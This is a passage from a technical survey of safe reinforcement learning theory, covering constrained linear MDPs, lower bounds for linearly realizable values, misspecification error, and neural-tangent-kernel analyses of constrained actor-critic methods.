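They also cover some action sets with gaps. Their example is a car that can either wait at a junction or accelerate hard to merge, with nothing safe in between. They assume that each state has a zero-cost action with a small ball of available actions around it, and that the set has no gaps close to the safety limit. The agent first chooses at random among actions at a fixed small distance $\epsilon$ from the safe one. These are all safe because the cost vector has length at most $\sqrt d$, so a move of length $\epsilon$ adds at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$ to the cost, which the assumption keeps below the limit. Once this phase has produced enough data, the estimated safe set no longer jumps, and the usual proof works.

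In both papers every state has a safe action, so no earlier action can leave the agent without one. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows states that are unsafe whatever the agent does next. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. It estimates which states are safe at the last step, permits an action at the step before only if all its possible next states are in that set, and repeats this back to the first step. The algorithm must be told in advance which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. If this information wrongly included an unsafe state, the algorithm might reject the best action forever, and if it left out an unsafe state that an action can reach, the agent would sooner or later end up there. The algorithm also needs a safe plan to start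 from, with an action for every state that the plan itself can reach.

Shi and colleagues use a model like that of Ding and colleagues for this, instead of a linear MDP. They argue that in a linear MDP any state can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This is too strong as a general claim, because tabular problems are also linear MDPs and many of them have avoidable states. But the argument does apply when many states and actions share a small number of features, which makes it hard to avoid unsafe states reliably. In the earlier environment with two features, for example, if both features are positive for every action and either of the two distributions can produce a crash, then every action can lead to a crash.

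Their regret bound is of order $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ depends on the safety margin of the initial plan. They also prove a lower bound containing the term $H/\Delta_c^2$, so at this level of safety, too, a narrow margin slows learning for any algorithm.

### What the simulations tested

The theory papers test their algorithms on small problems, which in most cases satisfy the assumptions by construction.

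| Simulation | Problem | Features | Steps per episode | Size of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitamura and colleagues, random tables | 5 states, 3 actions | one per table entry | 4 | chosen by hand: 1.0 |
| Kitamura and colleagues, media streaming | 6 states, 2 actions | one per table entry | 4 | chosen by hand: 2.0 |
| Kitamura and colleagues, random linear MDPs | 100 states, 3 actions | 5 | 4 | chosen by hand, value not listed |
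| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, synthetic | random linear MDPs | 5 | 3 | tuned |
| Same paper, Frozen Lake | 100 states, 4 actions | 100 | 1,000 | tuned |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues, merging car | continuous | 6 | 3 | not stated |

In tests by Kitamura and colleagues, averaged over ten runs, OPSE-LCMDP never violated the constraint and stopped using the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. They compared it with a version of Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, whose violations kept growing. They built this version from their own code by removing the safe-policy rule and the extra bonus and reversing the sign of the width on safety. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of pessimism, although three things changed at once. A third algorithm, which solves a linear program over the whole table, also had no violations on the small problems,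 but with 100 states it would have needed matrices with more than ten billion entries.

The bonuses in these runs did not come from the theorem. The theorem calls for a multiplier of order $dH$, which is 60 for the random tables if constants and logarithms count as 1, and Kitamura and colleagues used 1.0. They explain that they kept the values small for numerical stability and adjusted them to balance exploration against exploitation. With a width that small the proof no longer promises safety. The absence of violations is then an observation about these problems, much like a result for a neural agent. It does suggest that the design tolerates widths far below the proven ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to borrow it. (How large the bounds are as predictions comes up later.)

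The synthetic tests compared SLUCB-QVI with an unconstrained learner that had a fixed penalty for cost. Raising the penalty reduced both the violations and the reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations over 10,000 episodes. In Frozen Lake, a better-known task, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. To make it a linear MDP, the researchers used the true transition probabilities to solve a system of equations for the features, so the features already encoded how the ice behaves. They also gave the agent a safe action in every square. RSLUCB-QVI succeeded about as often as a competing method in which a teacher intervenes, with episodes a tenth as long. However, the limit allowed a 10% chance of falling in at each step, and an agent that used the full allowance would fall in within ten steps about 65% of the time.

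In Roknilamouki and colleagues' merging experiment, the car stayed in its lane throughout, although the theorem's safety guarantee did not apply. The problem had only six features and three steps, and lane-keeping was the only safety rule the agent had to learn, because a separate, previously trained module prevented collisions by blocking dangerous actions. With six features and $\epsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires an initial phase of at least 19,000 episodes of random safe actions, and the longest they tried had 2,000. The car is also not a linear MDP. Each action leads to one definite position and speed, and six fixed distributions cannot combine to give a different definite outcome for every point on a continuous road.

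## Whether learned features satisfy the linear assumption

The merging-car example had six features and still was not a linear MDP. For a deep RL agent, the obvious candidate for the feature map $\phi$ is the network's last hidden layer. After training DQN, an engineer could freeze the network up to and including that layer and give the layer's 256 outputs to one of the algorithms above. The regression, the widths and the pessimistic check could all be computed, but whether the guarantee would hold depends on what is linear in those features.

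### Three conditions

Three conditions matter here, and each one implies those above it in the list:

- Realizability: the optimal action values are linear, so $Q^*_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle$ for some weights $w_h$.
- Bellman completeness: the backup of any linear value estimate is again linear in $\phi$.
- Linear MDP: the rewards and transition probabilities themselves are linear in $\phi$.

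Training a value network pushes the features feeding its final layer towards realizability, because that layer has to produce good value estimates from them. Nothing in the training pushes them towards the other two conditions.

A small example shows how realizability can hold without completeness. From bay A, the warehouse robot earns 0.5 and then moves to a spot worth another 0.5. From bay B, it earns nothing and then moves to a spot worth 1. Both bays are worth 1, so a network trained only to predict value may give both the same single feature, 1. Let the two later spots have features 0.5 and 1. The optimal values are then exactly linear, with a weight of 1 at both steps. Suppose that midway through training the estimated weight for the later step is 0.9. The correct backup is $0.5+0.45=0.95$ for bay A and $0+0.9=0.90$ for bay B, and no single weight produces both because the bays share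 a feature. The regression returns a compromise that depends on how often the robot visited each bay. The confidence width allows for noise and the ridge penalty, but not for the error this compromise introduces.

Costs can make the problem worse. If the route out of bay A passes close to people and the route out of bay B does not, features trained on reward alone may still be identical for the two bays. A regression on those features then cannot distinguish the dangerous bay from the harmless one, however much data is used. A safe agent needs features that also represent cost values.

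Completeness is closer to full linearity than the definitions suggest. Jin and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states, each with two actions that have different features, and backups under *every* policy turn linear functions into linear functions, then the transitions must be linear. They also note that their regret proof requires the expected next value to be linear only for the value functions their algorithm can produce, which is a weaker condition than a linear MDP.

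### Linear optimal values are not enough

Realizability is enough in ordinary regression, and value networks are already trained toward it, but it is not enough in reinforcement learning. The first proof of this was for values that are only approximately linear.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, start from a binary tree. The agent goes left or right at each level, and exactly one of the $2^{H-1}$ states at the bottom gives a reward of 1. Without further help, an agent can only search the bottom states one by one. Du and colleagues then give every state a random unit vector as its features. In high dimensions, random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two different ones is within some small $\delta$ of 0, while the inner product of a vector with itself is 1. If the weights at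 each level equal the feature vector of the state on the path to the reward, the linear prediction is 1 for that state and within $\delta$ of 0 for all the others, so it matches the optimal values to within $\delta$ everywhere. About $H/\delta^2$ features are enough.

The features are useless all the same, because their random choice had nothing to do with where the reward is. To find a policy that earns at least half the reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

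$$\min\{2^H,\ \exp(d\delta^2/16)\},$$

even if it knows the whole tree apart from the reward. With 20 levels, 10,000 features and an error of 0.15, that is about a million episodes. With DQN's 256 features and an error of 0.1, the second term is about 1.2, so the theorem presents no obstacle. A very wide layer can therefore predict values quite accurately without containing any usable information about the environment, and a small prediction error means less there than it does in a narrow layer.

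Learning a policy directly, as PPO does, doesn't avoid this problem. Du and colleagues show that even when a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, finding a good policy can take a number of episodes exponential in the smaller of $H$ and $d$.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) settled the remaining case, where values are *exactly* linear, also in the negative. According to *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, an agent may need on the order of $\min(2^d,2^H)$ samples to estimate the optimal value to within a constant, even with a simulator that can start from any state. But the proof uses exponentially many actions, and the best action is better than the next by only an exponentially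 small amount, so the proof doesn't rule out that learning is easy when the best action is clearly the best.

Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that it does not. Their construction is simple enough to check by hand. There are $m$ places and one terminal state where nothing more happens. Each place $i$ has a unit vector $v_i$, and the product of any two different vectors lies between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. At place $i$, the agent can choose any other place $j$ as its action. Let

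$$p_{ij}=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle+\tfrac12,$$

which is between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. The agent reaches $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$ and otherwise falls into the terminal state. Its reward is $-\tfrac12 p_{ij}$, a small loss. One secret action, written $*$, is the exception. Whatever the agent's current place, it pays $p_{i*}$ and then leads to the terminal state. The features are $\phi(i,j)=p_{ij}\,v_j$.

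The secret action is worth $p_{i*}$, which is at least $\tfrac14$. Any other action $j$ is worth its small loss plus the chance of taking the secret action from the next place:

$$-\tfrac12 p_{ij}+p_{ij}\big(\langle v_j,v_*\rangle+\tfrac12\big)=p_{ij}\langle v_j,v_*\rangle .$$

The halves cancel. What remains is exactly linear in the features, with weights $v_*$, and it is at most $\tfrac34\times\tfrac14=\tfrac{3}{16}$. So the best action leads by at least $\tfrac1{16}$. (The full version of the paper adjusts the details so that a constant gap holds in every state.)

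An agent that knew $v_*$ would have solved the problem, but it has almost no way to learn $v_*$. The other actions have the same rewards and transitions whichever action is the secret one. The agent gets information only if it picks the secret action by luck or survives to the last step, where the rewards do depend on $v_*$. With 50 steps, the chance of surviving is below one in a million. There are about $e^{d/128}$ actions, so trying them all also takes exponentially long. Wang, Wang and Kakade note that a simulator makes problems with a constant gap tractable. Here, a simulator would let the agent start at the last step and learn $v_*$ quickly, but a robot in a real warehouse can't skip to the last step.

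It is less clear how much this matters for a real network. In this construction, 256 features allow only seven actions, and a thousand actions need almost 900 features. The results for problems with few actions are mixed. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that known algorithms need only a moderate number of samples when the number of actions is a small constant and the optimal state values are linear as well as the action values. But the computation can still be hard. Kane and colleagues build an environment with three actions in which finding a good policy amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle, the satisfiability problem 3-SAT. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, as many computer scientists assume, then learning takes time exponential in roughly the fourth root of $d$ or $H$, whichever is smaller.

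These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that good value features are enough for efficient learning. They don't imply that DQN will fail at any particular game, and it plainly succeeds at many. A constrained agent can always avoid violations by never leaving a known safe policy, but good value features don't guarantee that it will learn a better one in reasonable time.

A related result about logged data may be more troubling for safety. Chaudhry and Ren describe a theorem by Wang, Foster and Kakade showing that evaluating a given policy from a fixed dataset can require a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if the values of every policy are linear in the features and the data cover all directions in feature space. Checking that a policy stays within a cost budget is the same problem, with cost in place of reward.

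### Completeness and larger networks

Many proofs assume Bellman completeness because it removes these difficulties. Gene Li argues in *An Incomplete Theory for RL* that this assumption puts the theory at odds with practice. Enlarging the function class can only make realizability easier to satisfy, because the larger class still contains the optimal values, but adding a single function can break completeness. Practitioners freely enlarge their networks and do not expect the algorithm to break.

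Adding a feature can make a complete class incomplete. Suppose every action earns the same reward and the learner's class consists of the constant functions. This class is complete because the backup of a constant is a constant. If the designer adds a feature equal to 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, its backup is the probability that an action leads to the dock, which in general is not a combination of the two features. If the designer adds this probability as a third feature, completeness then requires the probability of reaching the dock in two steps, then in three, and so on. In a linear MDP with $d$ features, all these functions already lie in the class, but in other environments the designer may have to keep adding features indefinitely.

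Analyses assume completeness because an agent otherwise can't easily separate the error in its value estimate from the randomness of the environment. The agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus the value of the next state, but it sees only one next state per visit, so the squared difference includes both. If the class is complete, the best fit to the sampled targets is the true backup, and any remaining error is noise.

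Whether efficient learning needs completeness is still open. Li asks whether realizability would be enough if a single distribution over states gave reasonable weight to every state that any policy reaches, a property called coverability. The researchers who posed the problem expect that it would not. For learning from a fixed dataset, the corresponding conditions are already known to be insufficient. But an agent that can return to states it has visited before and continue from there needs only realizability and coverability to learn efficiently. This result is useful for training in simulators, but not much help for a robot learning among people.

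Li's objection is strongest for function classes of intermediate size. A class that contains every function is trivially complete, and a network large enough to fit any backup comes close to that. So enlarging a network may well break completeness at first and restore it later. But $d$, or whatever takes its place in the bound, then becomes enormous, which is the same problem that made the tabular construction useless at scale. A frozen last layer does not gain completeness this way, because its class contains only the linear combinations of its 256 features, however large the network that produced them.

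### Tests of pre-trained features

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) ran something close to the engineer's experiment in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They trained agents on six standard control tasks, using DQN on two and TD3, a similar method for continuous actions, on the other four. They kept the final policy as the target and froze the value network's last hidden layer as the feature map. They then estimated the target policy's value from a fixed dataset by linear regression on those features.

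This should have been easy, because the features came from the same task and were good enough to represent the target policy's values, and every dataset contained a million samples from the target policy itself. Wang and colleagues added to these either up to two million samples from random behaviour or a million from one of four weaker policies. They also chose the ridge penalty afterwards, picking the value that gave the smallest error, which nobody can do in a real application.

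The extra data made the estimates worse. These are the typical errors on two simulated walking robots for a regression method called least-squares temporal difference learning, averaged over five repetitions:

| Data | Hopper (values around 321) | Walker2d (values around 337) |
|---|---|---|
| target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| plus 0.5 million random samples | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| plus 1 million random samples | 13.2 | 45.6 |
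| plus 2 million random samples | 16.9 | 67.8 |

On Walker2d, the error rose from 4% to 20% of the value. If cost estimates were also off by 20%, a policy with a true cost of 25 might appear to have a cost of 20.

Fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the regression and backup many times, did worse. Wang and colleagues tested whether its error was small enough to distinguish the target policy from each of the four weaker ones, meaning smaller than the true difference in value. It was in five of the 24 comparisons, four of them on a single task. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine comparisons, including one on CartPole, where the true values are about 90.

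Errors of this size come from repeated multiplication. Suppose all the data come from a state with feature 1, whose successor has feature 2, and the agent discounts future reward by 0.99 per step. Each round sets the new weight to the reward plus $0.99\times2$ times the old weight, so any error in the weight grows by a factor of 1.98. After ten rounds it is more than 900 times as large. If half the data came from the successor instead, and the episode ended there, the factor would be about 0.4 and the error would die out. With many features, a matrix takes the place of this factor:

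$$L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\,\bar\phi_i^\top ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of a sample, $\bar\phi_i$ that of its successor under the target policy, and $\hat\Lambda$ the data matrix divided by the number of samples $N$, including the penalty. After $t$ rounds the initial error has been multiplied by $(\gamma L)^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Wang and colleagues prove that two conditions prevent the explosion. The first is completeness under the target policy, since a correct backup only averages the next values and cannot increase the largest error. The second is that the data resemble the target policy's behaviour. In every direction of feature space, the average squared feature of the successor states must be less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the data. With a discount of 0.99, it can exceed the data's average by only about 2%, which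 is why mixing in random behaviour does so much damage.

The experiments don't measure completeness directly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify the theoretical assumptions. Some of the error may come from directions in which the features hardly vary, where regression is unreliable even in a linear MDP. The agent also couldn't correct its mistakes by trying new actions, as an online learner would. Still, one would expect this pattern from features that are realizable but not complete. Random Fourier features, which are not trained, degraded in the same way. The CartPole result makes it hard to rely on a confidence width computed from the same features.

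### Features trained to make the environment linear

The networks in those tests had learned to predict value. A natural reply is to train features for linearity instead. In contrastive training, a network sees a state and an action together with a possible next state, and learns to tell real next states from ones picked at random from some distribution $q$. The ideal score for this task is the ratio $P(s'\mid s,a)/q(s')$. If the network computes its score as a product $\langle\phi(s,a),\nu(s')\rangle$ and gets it right everywhere, then

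$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\,\nu(s')\,q(s')\rangle,$$

which is the definition of a linear MDP, with $\mu(s')=\nu(s')q(s')$. Spectral methods arrive at the same form by factorising the table of transition probabilities and keeping its $d$ largest components. Features of either kind would separate bay A from bay B, because the two bays lead to different places. The method of Zhou and colleagues, which includes the neural version tested on Safety Gym, also learns features from transitions.

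However good the training, the environment limits how small the error can get. Take $N$ state-action pairs that each lead with certainty to a different next state. Their table of transition probabilities is the $N\times N$ identity matrix, and a model with $d$ features has to approximate it by a matrix of rank at most $d$. Measure the error $\zeta$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and the modelled probability of any set of next states. A standard inequality between the rank of a matrix, its trace and the size of its entries then gives

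$$d\;\ge\;N\left(\frac{1-2\zeta}{1+2\zeta}\right)^2 .$$

For an error of 0.01, $d$ must be at least $0.92N$. A deterministic game with a million distinct outcomes therefore needs more than 900,000 features, almost as many as a table would need. Random noise in the environment reduces the number needed, because neighbouring actions then share some of their next states.

In Du and colleagues' tree, by contrast, a small number of features could approximate every transition probability to within $\delta$. This kind of accuracy provides no guarantee, because tiny errors on a million next states can add up to a large total. Du and colleagues make the same distinction and note that algorithms with guarantees exist when the error is small in total variation.

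A high benchmark score for an agent with such features is evidence for the design but gives little information about $\zeta$. Training minimises an average error over the data, while the theorems require a bound at every state and action, including those the agent has not visited. The agent also cannot simply measure $\zeta$. Jin and colleagues point out that even in an exactly linear MDP, no algorithm can establish from a finite number of samples that its estimated transition probabilities are close to the true ones in total variation, because $\mu$ may have infinitely many degrees of freedom. Testing completeness is more realistic. A researcher could pick random weight vectors, back them up on fresh data and measure how much of the result the features fail to explain.

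### What a small error costs

Jin and colleagues also work out what happens when the environment is only close to linear. If both the transition probabilities, in total variation, and the rewards are within $\zeta$ of a linear model, the regret of a suitably adjusted version of their algorithm is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T}+\zeta\,d\,H\,T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the bound for an exactly linear MDP, and its average per step shrinks as training goes on. The second adds $\zeta dH$ to the bound at every step, for ever.

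With $d=H=10$, an error of 0.001 adds 0.1 per step to the bound, a tenth of the maximum reward. An error of 0.01 adds the full maximum reward of 1 per step, which makes the bound vacuous. These figures are underestimates because they leave out a constant and a logarithmic factor. Over a million steps with 99% confidence, the logarithmic factor is about 4.6, so the bound becomes vacuous at an error of roughly 0.002. With 256 features and episodes of 1,000 steps, the error $\zeta$ would have to be below four in a million for the bound to be non-vacuous, even without the logarithmic factor.

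Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound allows. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tests two variants of Jin and colleagues' algorithm in a deliberately corrupted linear MDP with 13 features, 10 steps and 1,024 actions. In one of the two states, each action led to an arbitrary fixed state with extra probability of up to $\zeta$, with $\zeta$ ranging from 0.05 to 0.4. Both variants still performed reasonably well, although even at $\zeta = 0.05$ the bound's extra term is 6.5 per step, more than six times the maximum reward. However, the corruption was random, and the bound must also hold for errors placed where they do the most harm.

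A regret bound degrades gradually as $\zeta$ grows, but even a small $\zeta$ can invalidate a claim of zero violations. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.35 per trip and the best linear fit puts the cost of some route at 0.34, but a blind corner that the features leave out adds 0.02. Once the width for that route falls below 0.01, the route passes the check and the robot takes it, at a true cost of 0.36. Later trips may pull the estimate up until the check rejects the route again, but by then the robot has broken the limit, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that it would.

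Errors also build up over an episode. Even an agent that knew the nearest linear model perfectly could misjudge a policy's expected cost by up to $\zeta H(H+1)/2$, since an error in one transition can affect the cost of all later steps. For 100 steps with costs between 0 and 1 and $\zeta=0.001$, this error could reach about 5. A policy that meets a budget of 25 in the linear model may have an expected cost of about 30 in the real environment.

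The designer can restore the guarantee by adding $\zeta$ to the safety margin. In the misspecified case, Jin and colleagues let their multiplier $\beta$ grow with the number of episodes, so the width in a well-explored direction levels off at around $\zeta H\sqrt d$ instead of shrinking to zero. With $d=H=10$ and $\zeta=0.001$, this is 0.03 per step, or 0.3 over an episode. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues deploys the safe policy until its width is below half the slack. If it used these widths, an agent whose safe policy had a slack of less than about 0.6 would repeat that policy forever and learn nothing else. The designer would also have to know an upper limit on $\zeta$ beforehand, and nobody has a way to compute one for a network's features.

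## Treating a wide neural network as a linear model

Freezing a trained layer gives the designer a fixed feature map, but nobody can bound its misspecification. Theorists who want guarantees for neural networks have mostly let the hidden layers train instead, but with a network so wide that the weights barely move. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are fixed from the start, and much of the linear theory carries over to it.

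### The gradient as a feature vector

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where the input $x$ encodes a state and an action, and let $\theta_0$ be the random weights it starts with. While the weights stay close to $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ is the rate at which the output changes with one weight. The gradient depends on the input but not on training, so it can serve as the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, with $\theta-\theta_0$ as the unknown weights. A network with a million weights therefore has a million features. The model is linear only in the weights, and the features can be as irregular in the input as the network itself.

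Nobody has to handle the million features one by one, because the predictions of ridge regression and its confidence widths depend only on inner products between feature vectors. The inner product of two gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

$$\kappa(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\rangle .$$

The kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ measures how much training on one input changes the network's estimate at another. If the estimate at $x$ is too low, one gradient step on the squared error raises the estimate at $x'$ by the learning rate times the size of the error times $\kappa(x,x')$. Suppose the warehouse robot underestimates the value of one route by 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the kernel between this route and another is 0.5. The step then raises the estimate for the other route by 0.05, whether or not that estimate was too low.

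For a network with one hidden layer the kernel is easy to work out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, use essentially

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $m$ is the width, $\sigma$ is the activation function, the inputs have length 1, and the output weights $b_j=\pm1$ stay fixed while the $w_j$ train. Differentiating gives

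$$\kappa(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

As the width grows, this average over random units converges to a fixed number, so all very wide networks of this kind share the same kernel. The common ReLU activation passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so its slope $\sigma'$ is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. The average is therefore the share of random units that both inputs switch on, $(180^\circ-\text{angle})/360^\circ$. For inputs of length 1, multiplying this share by their inner product gives a kernel of $1/2$ for identical inputs, $1/6$ for inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 for perpendicular ones.

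### Width and distance moved

The same small network shows when the expansion is accurate. Take a smooth activation whose slope is at most 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of input. The first-order expansion of unit $j$ is then wrong by at most half the squared distance that $w_j$ has moved. Adding up the units and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives

$$|f-f_{\text{lin}}|\;\le\;\frac{R^2}{2\sqrt m},$$

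where $R$ is the distance that all the weights together have moved. The linear part can change the output by as much as $R$, whatever the width. A wider network can therefore learn just as much while its nonlinear part shrinks, because each unit has to contribute less. With $R=5$ and 10,000 units, a typical unit moves by 0.05 from a starting length of about 1, and the error is at most 0.125. With 256 units a typical unit moves by 0.31 and the error may reach 0.78.

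ReLU networks need far more width because a small change in the weights can switch a unit on or off and change its slope abruptly. In Xu and Gu (2019), *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, the corresponding error for a deep ReLU network shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times the width, compared with four times for a smooth activation.

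Training in which the weights move this little is called the lazy regime. In the limit of infinite width, with the scaling above, gradient descent on a fixed dataset stays in it without help. At finite width most of the reinforcement-learning theorems enforce it. After each update the algorithm checks whether the weights have left a ball around $\theta_0$, and if they have, it moves them back to the nearest point inside. DQN and PPO do no such thing, so for them laziness is an assumption that someone would have to check. (Measurements of the kernel in trained agents follow in the next section.)

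### Neural Q-learning

Xu and Gu apply the expansion to Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Their agent collects data with a policy that never changes. At each step it compares its estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, adjusts the weights, and projects them back into the ball. After $T$ steps, the squared error of its action values, averaged over training and over the states that the policy visits, is at most

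$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big)+\tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{m^{1/6}}\Big).$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared distance between the optimal values and the closest function that the linearised network can represent inside the ball. More data shrinks the second term, and more width shrinks the third. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term is 30,000 times $\varepsilon$.

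That $\varepsilon$ may not be small. In Xu and Gu's scaling, the gradients have length of order $\sqrt m$ and the ball has radius of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the network's outputs can change only by a fixed amount, however wide the network is. But the true values can reach 100 when rewards go up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$.

The theorem also restricts the policy that collects the data. For every value estimate inside the ball and in every direction of gradient space, the average squared feature of the greedy actions must stay below $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the actions the policy takes. Wang and colleagues needed a similar condition to keep regression errors from exploding on frozen features. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between two actions whose gradients are perpendicular. A greedy agent might always take the first action, which doubles the average squared feature in the direction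 of that action's gradient. The condition then requires $\gamma^2<1/2$, or a discount factor below about 0.71, whereas agents with long horizons use factors close to 1.

The averaging is the more serious limitation for safety, because an estimate can be accurate on average over visited states and still be badly wrong at a rare, dangerous one. The pessimistic check described earlier needs an error bound at each state and action, which this theorem doesn't provide.

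### Guarantees for constraints

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to constrained problems. They study tasks that run indefinitely rather than in episodes, so they measure reward and cost as long-run averages per step, $J_r$ and $J_c$. The cost signal lies between $-1$ and 1, with higher values safer, and the constraint is $J_c\ge0$.

Both papers use an actor-critic method. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, and the critics are two neural networks, one that estimates action values for reward and one for cost. Training repeats the following steps:

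1. Hold the policy fixed and train both critics on fresh experience.
2. Use the critics to estimate which change in the policy would most improve reward plus $\lambda$ times safety, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier.
3. Change the policy slightly in that direction, then update $\lambda$ from the estimated cost.

The stronger result is in Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*. If training uses about $T$ steps of experience and produces policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, then with high probability over the initial critic weights

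$$J_r^{*}-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb E\big[J_r^{\pi_k}\big]\quad\text{and}\quad-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb E\big[J_c^{\pi_k}\big]$$

are both at most of order $1/\sqrt T+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}$, up to logarithmic factors. The last two terms measure how well the policy class and the linearised critics fit the problem.

The second quantity is an offsetting violation, and because it is taken in expectation, safe training runs can also cancel unsafe ones. Equivalently, the theorem covers a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, but not the last policy, which an engineer would normally deploy.

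The earlier result, by Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, had a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a bound of 0.01 takes 100 million steps at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one. Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) had already reached $T^{-1/2}$ for linear critics in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, provided that the learner is given the mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's starting point has little influence on where it is.

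Neural critics were slower because of the projection. A linear critic's errors are mostly noise, which averages out over many policy updates. Projection onto a ball is nonlinear, and in the available proofs it can turn some of that noise into systematic error, or bias. Satheesh and colleagues control this bias with long critic runs, dividing the $T$ steps into about $\sqrt T$ policy updates with $\sqrt T$ critic iterations each. A million steps therefore allow only about a thousand policy updates.

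Naskar and Aggarwal choose the length of each critic run at random. With $T$ equal to a million, a run always includes 56 iterations. With probability $1/2$ it continues to 112, with probability $1/4$ to 224, and so on by doubling, up to 917,504. If a run reaches $56\cdot2^h$ iterations, the algorithm takes the difference between the final estimate and the one halfway through, multiplies it by $2^h$, and adds it to the estimate after 56 iterations. The factor $2^h$ cancels the probability $2^{-h}$, so in expectation the differences form a chain in which everything cancels except the estimate from the longest run:

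$$\mathbb E[\hat Q]=Q_{56}+(Q_{112}-Q_{56})+(Q_{224}-Q_{112})+\dots+(Q_{917504}-Q_{458752})=\mathbb{E}[Q_{917504}],$$

where each $Q_n$ in the middle stands for an expected estimate after $n$ iterations. The average run has only about 784 iterations. The algorithm gets the bias of a very long run at a small fraction of the cost, and it can afford a number of policy updates proportional to $T$. It uses a similar trick for the length of the experience it samples, which removes the need to know the mixing time.

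However, the cost estimates are noisy. The rarest correction is multiplied by 16,384, so an individual estimate can be far off. The proof still holds because it averages over a huge number of updates, but a robot working around people has to act on each policy as it comes.

### What the constrained theorem requires

Naskar and Aggarwal's critic is a neural network in form, with any number of layers, but it is trained differently from a normal deep RL agent in almost every way.

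| Requirement of the theorem | Usual practice in deep RL |
|---|---|
| critic weights stay in a ball of radius about $\ln T$ around their start | weights move freely |
| each update uses the gradient at the initial weights | the gradient at the current weights |
| critics restart from the same initial weights after every policy change | training continues from the latest weights |
| output weights are random and never train | all layers train |
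| smooth activation, such as GELU or sigmoid | often ReLU |
| width proportional to the number of steps $T$ | a fixed width chosen beforehand |

The algorithm in the second row uses the initial gradient for every update, so it adjusts the weights along fixed features by design. The network is wide so that its actual output agrees with the linear model.

For smooth activations, the square of the nonlinear remainder shrinks as $1/m$. Both papers set $m$ proportional to $T$ to keep that square within the target of about $1/T$. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a million steps require a million units per layer and a trillion connections between two such layers. DQN's last hidden layer has 256 units, about 4,000 times fewer, and DQN takes a million frames just to finish lowering its rate of random actions. The bound of Satheesh and colleagues is looser for narrower networks. It contains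 a term $m^{-1/4}$, which is 0.25 per step for 256 units and 0.1 for 10,000, and further training does not reduce it.

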